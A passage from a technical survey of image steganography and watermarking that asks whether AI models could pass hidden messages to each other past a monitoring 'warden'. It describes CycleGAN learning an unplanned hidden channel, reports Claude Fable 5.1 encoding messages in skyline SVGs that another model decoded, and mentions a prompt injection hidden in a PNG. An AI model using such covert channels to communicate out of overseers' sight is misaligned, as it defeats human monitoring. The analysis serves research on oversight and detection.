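Sun and colleagues retested old and new methods under the same conditions. They hid written instructions in images from two collections, ALASKA#2 and DIV2K, and counted how often they recovered the whole text without an error.

| Method | PSNR on ALASKA#2 | Text fully recovered, ALASKA#2 | Text fully recovered, DIV2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLPSTNet | 41.6 dB | 98.3% | 92.0% |
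| FNNS | 35.6 dB | 92.7% | 89.0% |
| SteganoGAN | 40.2 dB | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| HiDDeN | 33.0 dB | 0% | 0% |
| RoSteALS | 27.7 dB | 0% | 0% |

HiDDeN recovered about 78% of the bits correctly, but a sentence can take up thousands of bits, so it could not recover text without errors. It was built for much shorter messages. *MetaSeal* (2025) likewise reports that HiDDeN never learned to recover 512 bits accurately.

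DeepMIH was the best method in the retest for hiding one picture in another. It runs the same calculation forwards to hide a picture and backwards to recover it. Its stego images had a PSNR of 44.1 decibels and its recovered pictures 47.8, against 32.6 and 33.9 for Baluja's method. *Breaking the Resolution Barrier* (2026) reports a smaller change to the cover, at 49.6 decibels, with the secret recovered at 44.2. Detectors trained on DeepMIH's output identified nearly all of its stego images despite their high PSNR.

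Messages that must survive editing are much shorter. *We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that good robust systems carry 100 to 200 bits. The paper introduces Chunky Seal, an enlarged version of Meta's Video Seal that carries 1,024 bits instead of 256. However, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports an independent test on a standard set of Kodak photographs in which only 78.9% of those bits were recovered correctly. By the formula used above for SteganoGAN, 1,024 bits at that accuracy are equivalent to only about 260 reliable bits.

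In the same test, Pixel Seal had the best overall results for images, with 48.3 decibels and 98.8% of bits correct after moderate JPEG compression. Yet all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of images. That figure would have been under 5% if the errors had been spread evenly, so they must be concentrated in difficult images. Adobe's TrustMark, which has built-in error correction, recovered its exact message every time, but it also reported a message in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none, depending on the version.

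Petrov and colleagues calculate that an image of 256 by 256 pixels should hold almost 100,000 bits even if the message has to survive severe cropping, although their most cautious estimate is only 904. To test whether images or networks set the limit, they trained Video Seal on a single plain grey image with no distortion. It failed to learn 1,024 bits. A far simpler network, with one layer to write and one to read, learned 2,048, and a hand-written rule stored 456,509 at 42 decibels. A plain grey image is very different from a photograph that will be cropped and compressed, but the experiment suggests that the images alone don't set the limit.

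Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, attribute part of the waste to redundancy in the internal values current decoders use. Their redesign carries up to 656 bits, compared with 256 for the best existing system with the same network architecture. It also adds a secret key, which the usual design lacks. Without a key, anyone who has the software can read the messages and forge new ones. Keeping the decoder's last layer secret would not help, since an attacker could mark some images with known messages and recover the layer by solving linear equations. The new key protects against forgery, but not necessarily against detection.

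A sender who only needs to convey the meaning of a sentence doesn't have to hide raw bits. In *Fast, Secure, and High-Capacity Image Watermarking with Autoencoded Text Vectors*, Evennou, Chappelier and Kijak (2025) turn the sentence into a list of 256 numbers and hide those in an image. The receiver needs a matching text network to turn the numbers back into words.

### The CycleGAN case

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a network that hid data although no one had designed it to, unlike the systems above, which people built for that purpose.

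CycleGAN is a method for turning one kind of image into another without matched pairs of examples. The team trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map F(x). A second, G, turns a map y into a photograph G(y). Two critics compare the results with real maps and real photographs. The loss also includes the term

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

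which is small when an image comes back unchanged from a round trip.

CycleGAN's designers meant this term to keep the map faithful to the photograph, with roads where there were roads. But a street map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many photographs fit the same map. If F produces an ordinary map, G has to fill in the missing details, and every error adds to the loss. If F also leaves a faint pattern that depends on those details, and G responds to it, the loss falls. The loss does not require the pattern to be visible to a person, and the critic does not penalize it as long as the map still passes for a real one. Training adjusts both networks at once, so it strengthens any such pattern along with G's response to it.

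The first clue was a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, yet the dots reappeared in exactly the same places in the reconstructed photograph. When the team amplified the map's local contrast, the areas that had looked empty were full of fine texture. A real map treated the same way did not show this extra signal.

They then damaged the map to see what the reconstruction depended on. Random noise of about three brightness levels, too faint to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise could. So did JPEG compression. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels shifted together, had almost no effect. G was therefore getting most of the detail from a faint, fine-grained signal rather than from the visible roads and blocks.

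Another test showed that the signal carried specific content. The team edited a tree onto a grass field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. When they added only one to an unrelated map, G did not always draw a tree, so the change was not a general symbol for "tree".

Finally, Chu and colleagues searched for small changes to a map that would make G produce a photograph of their choice, much as attackers search for pixel patterns that make a vision-language model produce a chosen output. They could do this with practically any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. The changes they needed became smaller as CycleGAN's training went on. They describe G as "cooperating" in the attack, in the sense that training made it increasingly sensitive to faint signals like those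 F produced.

They also say that the model learned to "cheat". That fairly describes the outcome from the designers' point of view, but it is not evidence of an intention to deceive. F and G are fixed calculations from image to image. The experiments revealed no representation of an overseer in either one, and the loss explains the results without it. F also did not choose what to send, since its signal was whatever G needed to rebuild that photograph.

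The case does show that a hidden channel can arise without anyone planning it. The conditions were a reward for passing information on, an intermediate image with no visible room for that information, and a check only on whether the image seemed normal. The same combination could occur in other systems that train several networks together, and the team advises caution with the losses used to train them. But anyone could see this channel by increasing the contrast, and mild compression destroyed it. As one remedy, the team suggests giving the map an additional channel in which F can store the detail openly. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a later scheme, by other researchers, that uses CycleGAN to hide data on purpose.

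### Why the pair has to train together

F and G learned to use their signal over 500 passes through the same training data, each adjusting to the other. Systems designed to hide data also depend on training both networks together. Tancik and colleagues write that they "explicitly train our decoder to cooperate with our encoder", whereas ordinary attacks on image classifiers leave the receiving network unchanged. Other parts of the training method are optional. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) leaves out the simulated distortions but still trains the encoder and decoder together, for messages of 64 to 4,096 bits.

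In HiDDeN's detection test, images from five models did not help a detector identify images from a sixth model with the same design and training data. This suggests that each encoder-decoder pair learns its own code, so a decoder from one pair would probably recover little of the data hidden by another.

FNNS is a partial exception because it doesn't require joint training. It belongs to a group of methods that, as Petrov and colleagues explain, keep the decoder fixed and adjust the image until the decoder outputs the right bits. The sender still needs the decoder itself to make these adjustments, and the receiver must use the same one.

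Two chatbots from different companies normally haven't been trained as an encoder and decoder for each other's images, and normally neither has the other's weights. To exchange hidden messages, they would need a code from another source, such as a written rule that both can follow or a convention that both learn from similar training.

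## Messages carried by the way an image is generated

The systems in the last section alter an existing picture, and most of them depend on two networks trained together. A sender who generates a picture from scratch can do without an existing picture or jointly trained networks. An image generator makes thousands of random choices every time it runs, and the sender can use the bits of a message in place of those choices. The receiver needs the same generator and a key to read the message.

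A generated image also has no original for the warden to compare it with. If Alice alters a photograph and the warden finds the original online, subtracting one from the other reveals the change. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) point out in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* that anyone can tell a fixed image from a modified copy, so a mark added afterwards cannot be undetectable without further assumptions. With a generated image, the warden can only check whether it looks like the generator's normal output, and an image that carries a message may be no different from that output.

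### Writing bits into the starting noise

Stable Diffusion makes a picture from starting noise, a set of 16,384 numbers normally drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the samplers these methods use, every later step is a fixed calculation, so the same noise, prompt and settings always give the same picture. *PRoADS*, a 2026 paper that hides messages in the starting noise of generated sound, notes that starting-noise methods differ mainly in how they turn the message into noise. It also mentions other diffusion methods that hide data in intermediate states or finished content.

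The simplest way is to store one bit in the sign of each number, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization*. Alice first encrypts her message, so that its bits look like coin flips. For each 0 she picks a random number s between 0 and 0.5, and for each 1 a random number between 0.5 and 1. She then computes

z = Φ⁻¹(s),

where Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts evenly spread numbers into Gaussian ones. Any s below 0.5 gives a negative z and any s above it a positive one. For the bits 0, 1, 1 she might pick 0.21, 0.90 and 0.58, which become −0.81, 1.28 and 0.20. She gives the generator these numbers as its starting noise and sends the picture. Bob runs the process backwards to estimate the noise, and reads each negative number as 0 and each positive one as 1.

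The noise keeps its usual distribution because a random bit only decides which half of the bell curve a number comes from. Let φ(z) be the height of the curve at z. A 0 produces numbers with density 2φ(z) on the negative side and none on the positive side, and a 1 does the reverse. If both bits are equally likely, the density on either side is

½ × 2φ(z) = φ(z),

the same as for ordinary noise. A warden who recovered Alice's noise exactly would find nothing unusual in it. The generator also treats her noise like any other, so her pictures have the same distribution as innocent ones made from the same prompt.

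This only works if the bits look random, which encryption ensures. Without encryption, ordinary English text stored in the usual way would make every eighth number negative, because the first of every eight bits is 0. An unencrypted message with 60% ones would give about 9,830 positive numbers, where a warden expects 8,192, give or take 64.

The noise can also carry a whole picture. *SemSteDiff* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) turns a secret photograph back into noise using a text description of its content, then generates an innocent-looking picture from that noise using a different description. The receiver reverses both steps, with the two descriptions as keys. In simulations of a radio channel with as much noise as signal, the receiver's reconstruction was 4.14 decibels better than an eavesdropper's. The eavesdropper's typical error was therefore only about 1.6 times as large as the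 receiver's, which is much weaker protection than encryption gives to bits.

### Where errors enter

Bob's estimate of the noise is never exact. The generator approximates a continuous process in a few dozen steps, and reversing those steps introduces small errors. In Stable Diffusion, he must also turn the picture back into a latent, and the encoder does not perfectly undo the decoder. He may not know the prompt, which influenced every step. Saving the image rounds brightness values to whole numbers, and compression changes them further.

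A bit flips only if the error is larger than the number's distance from zero, so the bit carried by the 0.20 in the example is much more likely to flip than the one carried by the 1.28. If Bob's errors are also Gaussian, with standard deviation τ, the share of wrong bits is arctan(τ)/π, or about 3% when τ is 0.1 and about 12% when τ is 0.39.

Li and colleagues' basic method recovered 92.9% of bits from PNG files, which use lossless compression, and 84.2% from JPEG files at quality 50. To reduce the errors, Bob can decode his estimated latent into a picture, compare it with the one he received and adjust the latent to shrink the difference. About 100 adjustments raised the figures to 98.5% and 88.2%. Alice's pictures stay the same, so they are no easier to detect. By the Shannon formula in the last section, 16,384 bits at 88.2% accuracy can carry at most about 7,800 reliable bits. That is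 far more than the 100 to 200 bits that good robust systems carry, though messages in those systems also have to survive other kinds of editing.

Another remedy is to use a generator that is easier to reverse. *Accurate Latent Inversion for Generative Image Steganography via Rectified Flow* (2025) identifies inaccurate reversal as the main obstacle and replaces the usual sampler with a more stable one.

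Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography*, instead give up exactly Gaussian noise. They had found that noise with a slightly larger spread was easier to recover than the standard kind. In their method Alice and Bob share a seed that lets both produce the same Gaussian number n. Alice adds a value u that depends on her bit and divides by σ to bring the spread back close to 1:

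x = (u + n) / σ.

Bob estimates x, multiplies by σ, subtracts n and picks the nearest value of u. Because he knows n, every bit has the same margin for error. In the one-bit version for Stable Diffusion, u is about ±1.09 and σ is about 1.48, so an error in his estimate of x must exceed 0.74 to flip a bit. Larger payloads use more possible values of u.

Xu and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with a model that generates pixels directly. These are the percentages of bits they recovered:

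| Bits per noise value | Pixel model, undamaged | Stable Diffusion, undamaged | Pixel model, JPEG quality 90 | Stable Diffusion, JPEG quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99 | 97.83 | 50.24 | 88.67 |
| 2 | 99.06 | 89.84 | 50.12 | 78.21 |
| 4 | 97.04 | 69.73 | 50.18 | 64.79 |
| 8 | 95.10 | 59.67 | 50.51 | 57.52 |

The pixel model can carry a lot of data if the file arrives intact, but after light compression Bob can only guess at the message. Stable Diffusion loses some bits even when the file is undamaged, but its encoder filters out much of the damage done to the file afterwards. As the team added noise to a picture, the disturbance grew about 40 times more slowly in the latent than in the pixels.

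Blurring and random specks reduced accuracy more than JPEG compression did. With one bit per value, Stable Diffusion gave 79.2% accuracy at JPEG quality 50, 67.2% after a strong blur, and 69.9% after random black and white specks replaced 1% of the pixels. A competing method, which mixes the message across many noise values with a large random matrix, did better on compression, with 94.2% accuracy at JPEG quality 90.

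Packing in more bits can also backfire. Four bits per value put 65,536 bits into a Stable Diffusion picture, but about 30% come out wrong even without compression. By the same formula that is worth about 7,600 reliable bits, against 13,900 for one bit per value. (The errors probably fall mostly on the least significant bits, so a code designed for that could recover more.)

### Cachin's criterion

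The first section used the relative entropy D(P_C ‖ P_S) to measure how far Alice's images differ from those of an innocent sender. Cachin's criterion puts a limit on it. A method is ε-secure against a passive warden if

D(P_C ‖ P_S) ≤ ε,

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. A small ε limits every possible detector, including ones that nobody has built yet.

Nobody can calculate P_C for photographs. But if Alice would otherwise send a picture from a known generator, P_C is the distribution of that generator's output, and the sign method matches it. If the bits are truly random, the divergence is zero and no test can detect the message. Bits encrypted with an ordinary cipher look random only to someone with limited computing power, so in that case the guarantee is only that no feasible test can detect the message.

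Approximate Gaussian Mapping does not meet the criterion in Stable Diffusion. Xu and colleagues estimate a divergence of 0.039 per noise value for the one-bit version. Because the divergences of independent values add up, 16,384 values give a total of about 640, far from zero. Yet when the team trained a detector on 20,000 stego and 20,000 ordinary images, with some held back for testing, it was wrong 47% of the time, close to guessing.

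The next experiment explains much of the gap. The images came from many prompts, and the differences between subjects hid the traces of the message. On the eight-bit version, the same type of detector was wrong 44.8% of the time with varied prompts and 0.2% of the time when all the pictures used one prompt. These detectors also examined only the finished pictures. A warden with a copy of the generator could run it backwards and test the noise directly.

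### Hiding by choosing among pictures

Alice can hide a message without controlling the noise. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) describes a method that works on any channel she can sample from. Alice and Bob share a key K and a counter N. A function F_K(N, d) assigns each picture d a 0 or 1 that looks random to anyone without the key.

To send a bit, Alice draws a picture and checks whether its assigned value matches. If it does, she sends it. If it doesn't, she draws a second picture and sends that one whatever its value. For a random function, the chance that she sends a particular picture d is

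½ P(d) + ½ P(d) = P(d),

exactly its chance of appearing innocently. When the two draws differ, the value Bob computes is right three times out of four, half the time because the first picture matched and a quarter of the time because the second happened to. Alice therefore repeats the bit and Bob takes a majority vote. With 21 pictures per bit, the vote goes wrong about 0.6% of the time.

The proof shows that a warden who knows the method and the channel, and may even choose the hidden messages, cannot tell Alice's pictures from pictures with no hidden message without breaking F_K.

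A faster version hides several bits at once by drawing samples until the function gives the right string. Eight bits take about 256 draws, and 20 bits take about a million. In the 2009 journal version, Hopper and colleagues prove that a method that relies only on sampling and must work on every channel cannot do much better. It can send about log₂ t bits with t draws, so a chatbot that picks one picture out of sixteen is limited to about four bits. This limit does not apply to the sign method, because Alice sets the noise herself instead of waiting for a suitable picture.

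### Minimum entropy coupling

These two methods raise the question of how much data can be hidden perfectly. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) use couplings to answer it in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution that leaves each one unchanged when considered alone.

Suppose a generator produces picture A 60% of the time and picture B 40% of the time, and Alice wants to send one random bit. For a 0 she always sends A. For a 1 she sends B four times out of five and A otherwise. A then appears in 50% + 10% = 60% of cases, the same as the generator's normal rate. If Bob receives B, he knows the bit was 1. If he receives A, the bit was 0 with probability 5/6. On average he learns 0.61 bits.

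Alice could also ignore her message and send A or B at random. That is a coupling too, and equally undetectable, but Bob learns nothing. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that an encoding method is perfectly secure exactly when it comes from a coupling. The most efficient such method uses the coupling with the lowest joint entropy, meaning the one in which the message and the picture, taken together as a pair, are least uncertain. (The sign method is a coupling between coin flips and Gaussian noise.)

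Their practical version suits models that generate an image one colour value at a time. At each step, Alice couples the next value with the part of the message about which Bob is still most uncertain. Bob repeats the calculation and updates his estimate of the message until little uncertainty remains. The team tested this on 32-by-32-pixel images, text and speech, using random 80-bit messages. The measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while three earlier methods and a variant generally had divergences many orders of magnitude larger.

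Finding the best coupling exactly is too slow in general, so the team used an approximation whose entropy is within one bit of the minimum. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) objects that this continually loses capacity. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) adds that the method makes some bit errors and takes too much computation when each step has tens of thousands of options. However, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues measured errors in fewer than one in a million bits at their chosen stopping point.

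### What the guarantees assume

All these methods need a shared key, and Alice has to use it differently for each picture. If she sends two pictures with the same encrypted bits, a warden who recovers the noise will find that all 16,384 signs match, when only about half would match by chance. A shared counter solves this, provided both sides keep it synchronized.

They also need exact knowledge of what counts as normal. Alice's pictures match the generator's output, but that won't help her if she usually posts photographs or if her prompts are strange. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that normal content also changes with time and context, and that even good generators only approximate real images. Hopper and colleagues warn that their proof fails if the source of samples is imperfect. Image generators come much closer to a perfect source than human senders did, because software can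 make independent draws and start over from an earlier point, which a person asked for innocent pictures cannot do.

An AI agent can set every noise value only if it runs the generator's code, but some services accept a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* describes a scheme in which the sender needs to control only the seed. The seed can also be the message itself, as *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) shows for text. The receiver tests all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds to find the one that would have produced the text. With a known prompt and 300 tokens, this took under 35 seconds on one graphics processor, with accuracy of up to 100% depending on the model and subject. For images, Bob could presumably compare his estimated noise with the noise from each seed,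 but the team tested only text.

Finally, the proofs assume that the image arrives unchanged. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' method depends on this most heavily, because Bob calculates the probabilities for each colour value from the values before it, so one altered value can make all his later calculations wrong. In the sign method, Bob loses some of the bits, and an error-correcting code can restore them. Such codes add regularities, so Alice has to encrypt after adding the code.

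### Watermarks in the starting noise

A company can use the same channel openly to watermark the images it generates. It holds the key and usually only needs to learn whether an image came from its model. Gunn and colleagues describe two earlier watermarks when comparing them with their own, so those descriptions come from a competitor.

Tree-Ring treats the noise an image is generated from as a sum of waves and sets certain groups of them, arranged in concentric rings, to zero. A detector reverses the generation process to estimate that noise and checks whether those waves are unusually weak. The mark carries no message beyond its presence. It makes the noise visibly non-Gaussian, and Gunn and colleagues trained a network to recognise the pattern and used it to remove the mark with little effect on the picture.

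Gaussian Shading, in its basic form, fixes the sign of every noise value and lets only the sizes vary, which amounts to the sign method with a message that never changes. Any single picture has the right distribution if the signs were chosen at random, but all pictures made with one key have the same signs. Gunn and colleagues found that pictures from the same prompt became visibly more alike. But the mark should be durable. If JPEG compression leaves 80% of the signs intact, about 13,100 of 16,384 will match the key, compared with about 8,200 in an unmarked picture.

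A pseudorandom code avoids the repetition by producing a new sign pattern for every picture. Christ and Gunn introduced these codes in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). The key is a secret list of checks, each covering a few positions in the noise. The number of negative values at those positions is even for nearly every check in a marked picture, but for only about half the checks in an unmarked one.

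Suppose each check covers three positions and 10% of the signs are wrong. If the marked pattern originally passed every check, about 756 out of 1,000 checks still pass, compared with 500, give or take 16, by chance. With ten positions per check, only about 554 pass, so the mark is less robust, but the checks are harder for an outsider to discover. According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), the security of existing codes depends on the assumption that finding hidden parity rules in noisy data is very hard.

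Gunn and colleagues encoded 512 bits robustly in this way, and up to 2,500 when nobody tried to remove the mark. An image classifier could not learn to detect the mark, although it quickly learned to detect every other scheme they tested. But the security proof does not cover the settings they used, and they advise against using the scheme for "undetectability-critical applications". Any two people with the same generator and key could use the method to exchange messages, since the keyholder does not have to be a company.

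### Marks in products people use

Microsoft Paint adds an invisible watermark to images after generating them. In August, the software developer Xusheng Li traced the process in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* (2026). When a user asks Paint for a picture, the program sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation, and the server returns the moderated prompt and a 16-byte identifier. On some computers, a local copy of Stable Diffusion then makes the picture, and Paint writes the identifier into its pixels. With a starting byte and a checksum, the message is 144 bits long, and Paint embeds each bit at least three times.

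Turning off the visible Copilot logo does not affect the hidden mark. If the marking fails, Paint reports an error and withholds the picture, while Photos only logs the problem and returns the picture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*. The identifier does not name anyone, so Microsoft could trace it to a user only if it keeps records linking identifiers to users.

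*InvisMark* suggests that a message of this length can survive editing. The paper reports that its neural watermark, which also works on finished pictures, carries 256 bits with over 97% accuracy after various edits, enough for a 16-byte identifier with error correction. There is no sign that Paint uses this watermark.

Google tags pictures from its AI tools with a nearly invisible watermark called SynthID. According to TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, a developer claimed to have extracted it by averaging 200 images from Google's Gemini, many of them almost black. Averaging would reveal a pattern that is the same in every picture, because the varying content cancels out. Google denies that the developer's method can remove the mark or insert it into other images. OpenAI reportedly uses a pixel watermark as well as signed metadata because, according to Glitchwire's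 *X user claims to have extracted GPT Image 2's hidden watermark*, screenshots and most social platforms strip the metadata.

The methods with published details compare as follows. The first two rows give raw bits, before any error correction.

| Method | Bits per image | Who holds the key | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of the starting noise | 16,384 | Sender and receiver | 88% of bits after JPEG at quality 50 |
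| Approximate Gaussian Mapping, one bit per value | 16,384 | Sender and receiver | 79% of bits after JPEG at quality 50 |
| Tree-Ring | Presence only | Provider | Several kinds of editing, but not an attack by a network trained on the pattern |
| Gaussian Shading, basic form | Presence only | Provider | Probably heavy compression, judging by how many signs survive |
| Pseudorandom-code watermark | 512 | Provider | Removal attacks that leave the picture in good condition |
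| Microsoft Paint | 144, including a 128-bit identifier | Microsoft issues the identifier | Some damage, since each bit appears at least three times |

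## Whether a model that can read hidden text can also send it

The methods in the last two sections need equipment that a chatbot normally lacks, such as a matching decoder, control over a generator's starting noise, or a secret key. There is a tempting argument that two chatbots could exchange hidden messages anyway:

1. Models register content in images that people miss.
2. So they can decode messages that somebody hides there.
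3. A model that can decode such messages can also write them.
4. Two models can share a code without arranging one first.

If all four claims hold, any two models that pass pictures to each other could also pass messages, with no key and no help from people. But each claim needs its own evidence, and the quality of that evidence varies a lot.

### Registering content that people miss

This is the best supported of the four claims. Models read text at 2% opacity, letters about a millimetre high, and text that appears only after software shrinks the image. Sood (2026) also reports, in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, that a harmless-looking image could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

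People also see things that models miss, such as soft shading behind sharp outlines. Thorsberg (2026), in *Designers and Computer Scientists Create New Decoy Fonts That Humans Can Read*, describes a font that layers two messages in a similar way. So models don't simply see better than people. But this doesn't help the warden much, because a sender needs only one kind of content that the receiver can read and the warden overlooks.

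A more serious problem is that text hidden from people is not hidden from other models, so a warden who runs a vision-language model over every picture sees much the same thing as the receiver.

### What Fable 5.1 drew

Kezin and colleagues tested writing and reading together in October 2026. They gave Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum reasoning effort, 50 short messages and told it to draw an ordinary-looking SVG image that hid each one. They did not suggest how to hide them. Another Fable session then received a screenshot of each image, without the drawing code, and had to say whether it contained a message and what the message was.

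Fable's schemes fell into five families, all of which gave each letter its own visual element. In 33 of the 50 pictures, Fable drew a row of similar objects and set the height of each by its letter's place in the alphabet. Of these, 23 were night skylines in which each building stood for a letter, read from left to right, and the moon and stars encoded nothing. Other pictures used the tilt of objects, or fill colours based on UTF-8, a standard for storing text as numbers. According to Dellinger, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the team tested more briefly, tended to use Morse code and acrostics, in which the first letters of successive words or lines spell the message.

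The night sky with the moonshine message shows how exact the drawing is. SVG measures vertical positions downwards from the top edge. Fable put a star at 30 for a space, 35 for A, 40 for B and so on, or

y = 30 + 5n,

where n is the letter's place in the alphabet and 0 for a space. T is the 20th letter, H the 8th and E the 5th, so the first four stars, from left to right, are at 130, 70, 55 and 30, which spells "THE ". The T is the lowest of the four stars.

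Each star can take 27 positions, so it carries log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. The message has 34 letters and 6 spaces, so its 40 stars carry about 190 bits. A good robust watermark carries a similar amount, 100 to 200 bits, while the last-digit method carries three million. The star code therefore suits a short sentence but could not carry a file. Finer placement would not help much, because if Fable halved the step from 5 units to 2.5, each star would have about twice as many positions but would carry only one more bit.

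### Reading the pictures back

The new Fable session recovered 39 of the 50 messages, or 78%. Astra, given the same pictures, recovered 44, or 88%.

Astra's lead is too small to show that it is the better reader. Both models were given the same pictures, so only those that one model read and the other missed can show a difference between them. Fable missed 11 and Astra missed 6. If Fable missed everything that Astra missed, the models differed on five pictures, all in Astra's favour, and chance would give all five to one model or the other 6.25% of the time. If none of their misses overlapped, Astra won on 11 pictures and Fable on 6, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Whatever the overlap, the result does not reach the usual 5% threshold. The experiment does show that another company's model can read Fable's pictures roughly as well as Fable can.

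Dellinger notes that both decoders were told to look for hidden messages and could use Python. Measuring the image with a program probably matters a lot, because recovering a 34-letter message 78% of the time, without correcting any mistakes from context, requires reading 99.3% of letters correctly. Dellinger also mentions that one user needed quite leading prompts before Fable 5.1 and Astra found the message in the night sky. The 78% and 88% are therefore success rates for models already told to look for a message. A model that receives a picture during other work may not look for one.

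Experiments with text help explain where decoding goes wrong. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* tests senders and decoders separately. It covers 7,200 texts in which Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to hide a short message in an ordinary answer. The models followed one of six encoding rules, such as writing the message in binary or in the first letters of sentences, and the decoder knew the rule. In 168 texts, a checking program found the message but the decoder did not.

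Using 72 of Gemini's texts, the team then split decoding into two steps, extracting the symbols and turning them into a message. Given the correct symbols, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed all 72 messages and Claude Haiku 4.5 reconstructed 56. When they had to extract the symbols themselves, they reconstructed 29 and 25 respectively, so most of the difficulty was in extraction. In a picture, the corresponding step is measuring the stars, which a Python program can do very accurately. This may be one reason the image decoders did so well, although they were also newer models.

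A decoder can also give the right answer without reading every letter. The team changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts that Gemini had already decoded correctly. Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the changed one four times. For example, it still answered "media molds us" when the message had become "meeia molds us". When the team replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was not simply guessing from the topic. It seems to have read most of the symbols and filled in the rest from its knowledge of English. The image decoders could have done the same with Fable's messages, so their scores may overstate how accurately they read the pictures, and random strings would be a fairer test.

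Models can decode some hidden messages, but contrary to the argument, this doesn't follow from their ability to see fine detail. A model that can read very faint letters may still fail to recognize that a row of buildings represents letters.

### Invisible messages and unremarked ones

A message is invisible if people cannot make out its marks, as with text at 2% opacity, and unremarked if they see the marks but don't suspect that they mean anything. The stars in Fable's night sky are unremarked. Anybody can see all of them, and a person with a reason to be suspicious could read the message with a ruler and some patience, without help from a model.

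Raising a picture's contrast exposes many invisible messages, but not one encoded in the plainly visible buildings of a skyline. But such a message can go unnoticed only if the picture seems natural where it appears. A night skyline suits a greeting card but looks odd in a reply to a question about invoices. Repetition is also a risk for the sender, since a warden who notices that nearly half of a model's pictures are night skylines has a reason to start measuring the buildings.

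Fable's experiment supports the claim that a model can write hidden messages, but it doesn't depend on models detecting things that people miss. The star code would work just as well if people had the same eyesight as models.

The pictures with coded fill colours are somewhere in between. If each of a shape's three colour values stands for one character, "THE" becomes 84, 72 and 69, a dull greyish brown. A person sees the shape but cannot tell 72 from 73, while a program can read the exact values if nobody has compressed the file. Kezin and colleagues show one example from each of the five families, and the new Fable session decoded all of them except the coded colours. One picture is weak evidence, but it makes sense that exact colour values would be harder to notice than heights.

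A model that writes drawing code could, in principle, also send an invisible message using the same kind of faint text that attackers use against models. SVG has an opacity setting for text, so hiding a sentence at 2% opacity takes a single attribute. But this would be a poor way to keep a secret, because the warden's model could read the message as easily as the receiver's could, and the sentence would appear as plain text in the drawing code. Faint text is not among the five families that Kezin and colleagues found.

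### Whether reading implies writing

The main objection to inferring that a model can write hidden messages because it can read them concerns patterns that attackers find by optimisation. An outsider plans and runs that search, not the model. The model may respond to the finished pattern every time and still have no ability to draw it, much as a person who falls for an optical illusion may have no idea how to design one. In an ordinary conversation, a model cannot access its own weights or compute gradients through itself. Responding to such patterns is therefore poor evidence that a model could send them.

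That seems right about the patterns, but Fable didn't need them, because drawing code let it place each star directly. The code also made the message fairly robust, because resizing keeps the relative heights of buildings and stars, and a screenshot usually preserves them well enough to measure.

Tools weaken the objection further. An agent that can run programs can hide bits in a file's last binary digits without knowing anything about how models perceive images. It could also download an open model's weights and run the optimisation on that model. The resulting patterns would probably not work on a commercial receiver, since patterns from open models rarely carry over to the newest models.

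An agent can also draw something, look at the result and revise it. *Hiding Figures* describes a small example. The cover of Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* shows a single curve beside a double one, and a viewer has to trace the lines to tell which is which. A person challenged Fable 5, working through the coding tool Claude Code, to draw a pair of figures that nobody could tell apart without tracing the lines. Fable needed three rounds to produce a figure that met the challenge, and then ran two experiments on itself. The example suggests that a model with tools can study its own perception by trial and error, without gradients, although a person set the task and the figures were a puzzle rather than a hidden message.

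Even a model with full control over its output may read a code better than it writes it, because writing requires keeping the result natural as well as getting the code right. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* includes a rule that puts the message in the first letters of alternate sentences. A message of L letters needs at least 2L − 1 sentences, or 13 for "monster". GPT-5.4-mini placed all the letters correctly in only 17 of 400 texts, but it recovered the message from all 17. Gemini 3.5 Flash placed them correctly in 338 texts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 262.

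Of GPT-5.4-mini's 383 failures, 337 were too short. That could reflect a habit of brief answers more than a lack of skill, and a firmer instruction might have fixed some of them. Still, anyone who had tested only how well the model reads the code would have badly overestimated how often it sends a correct message.

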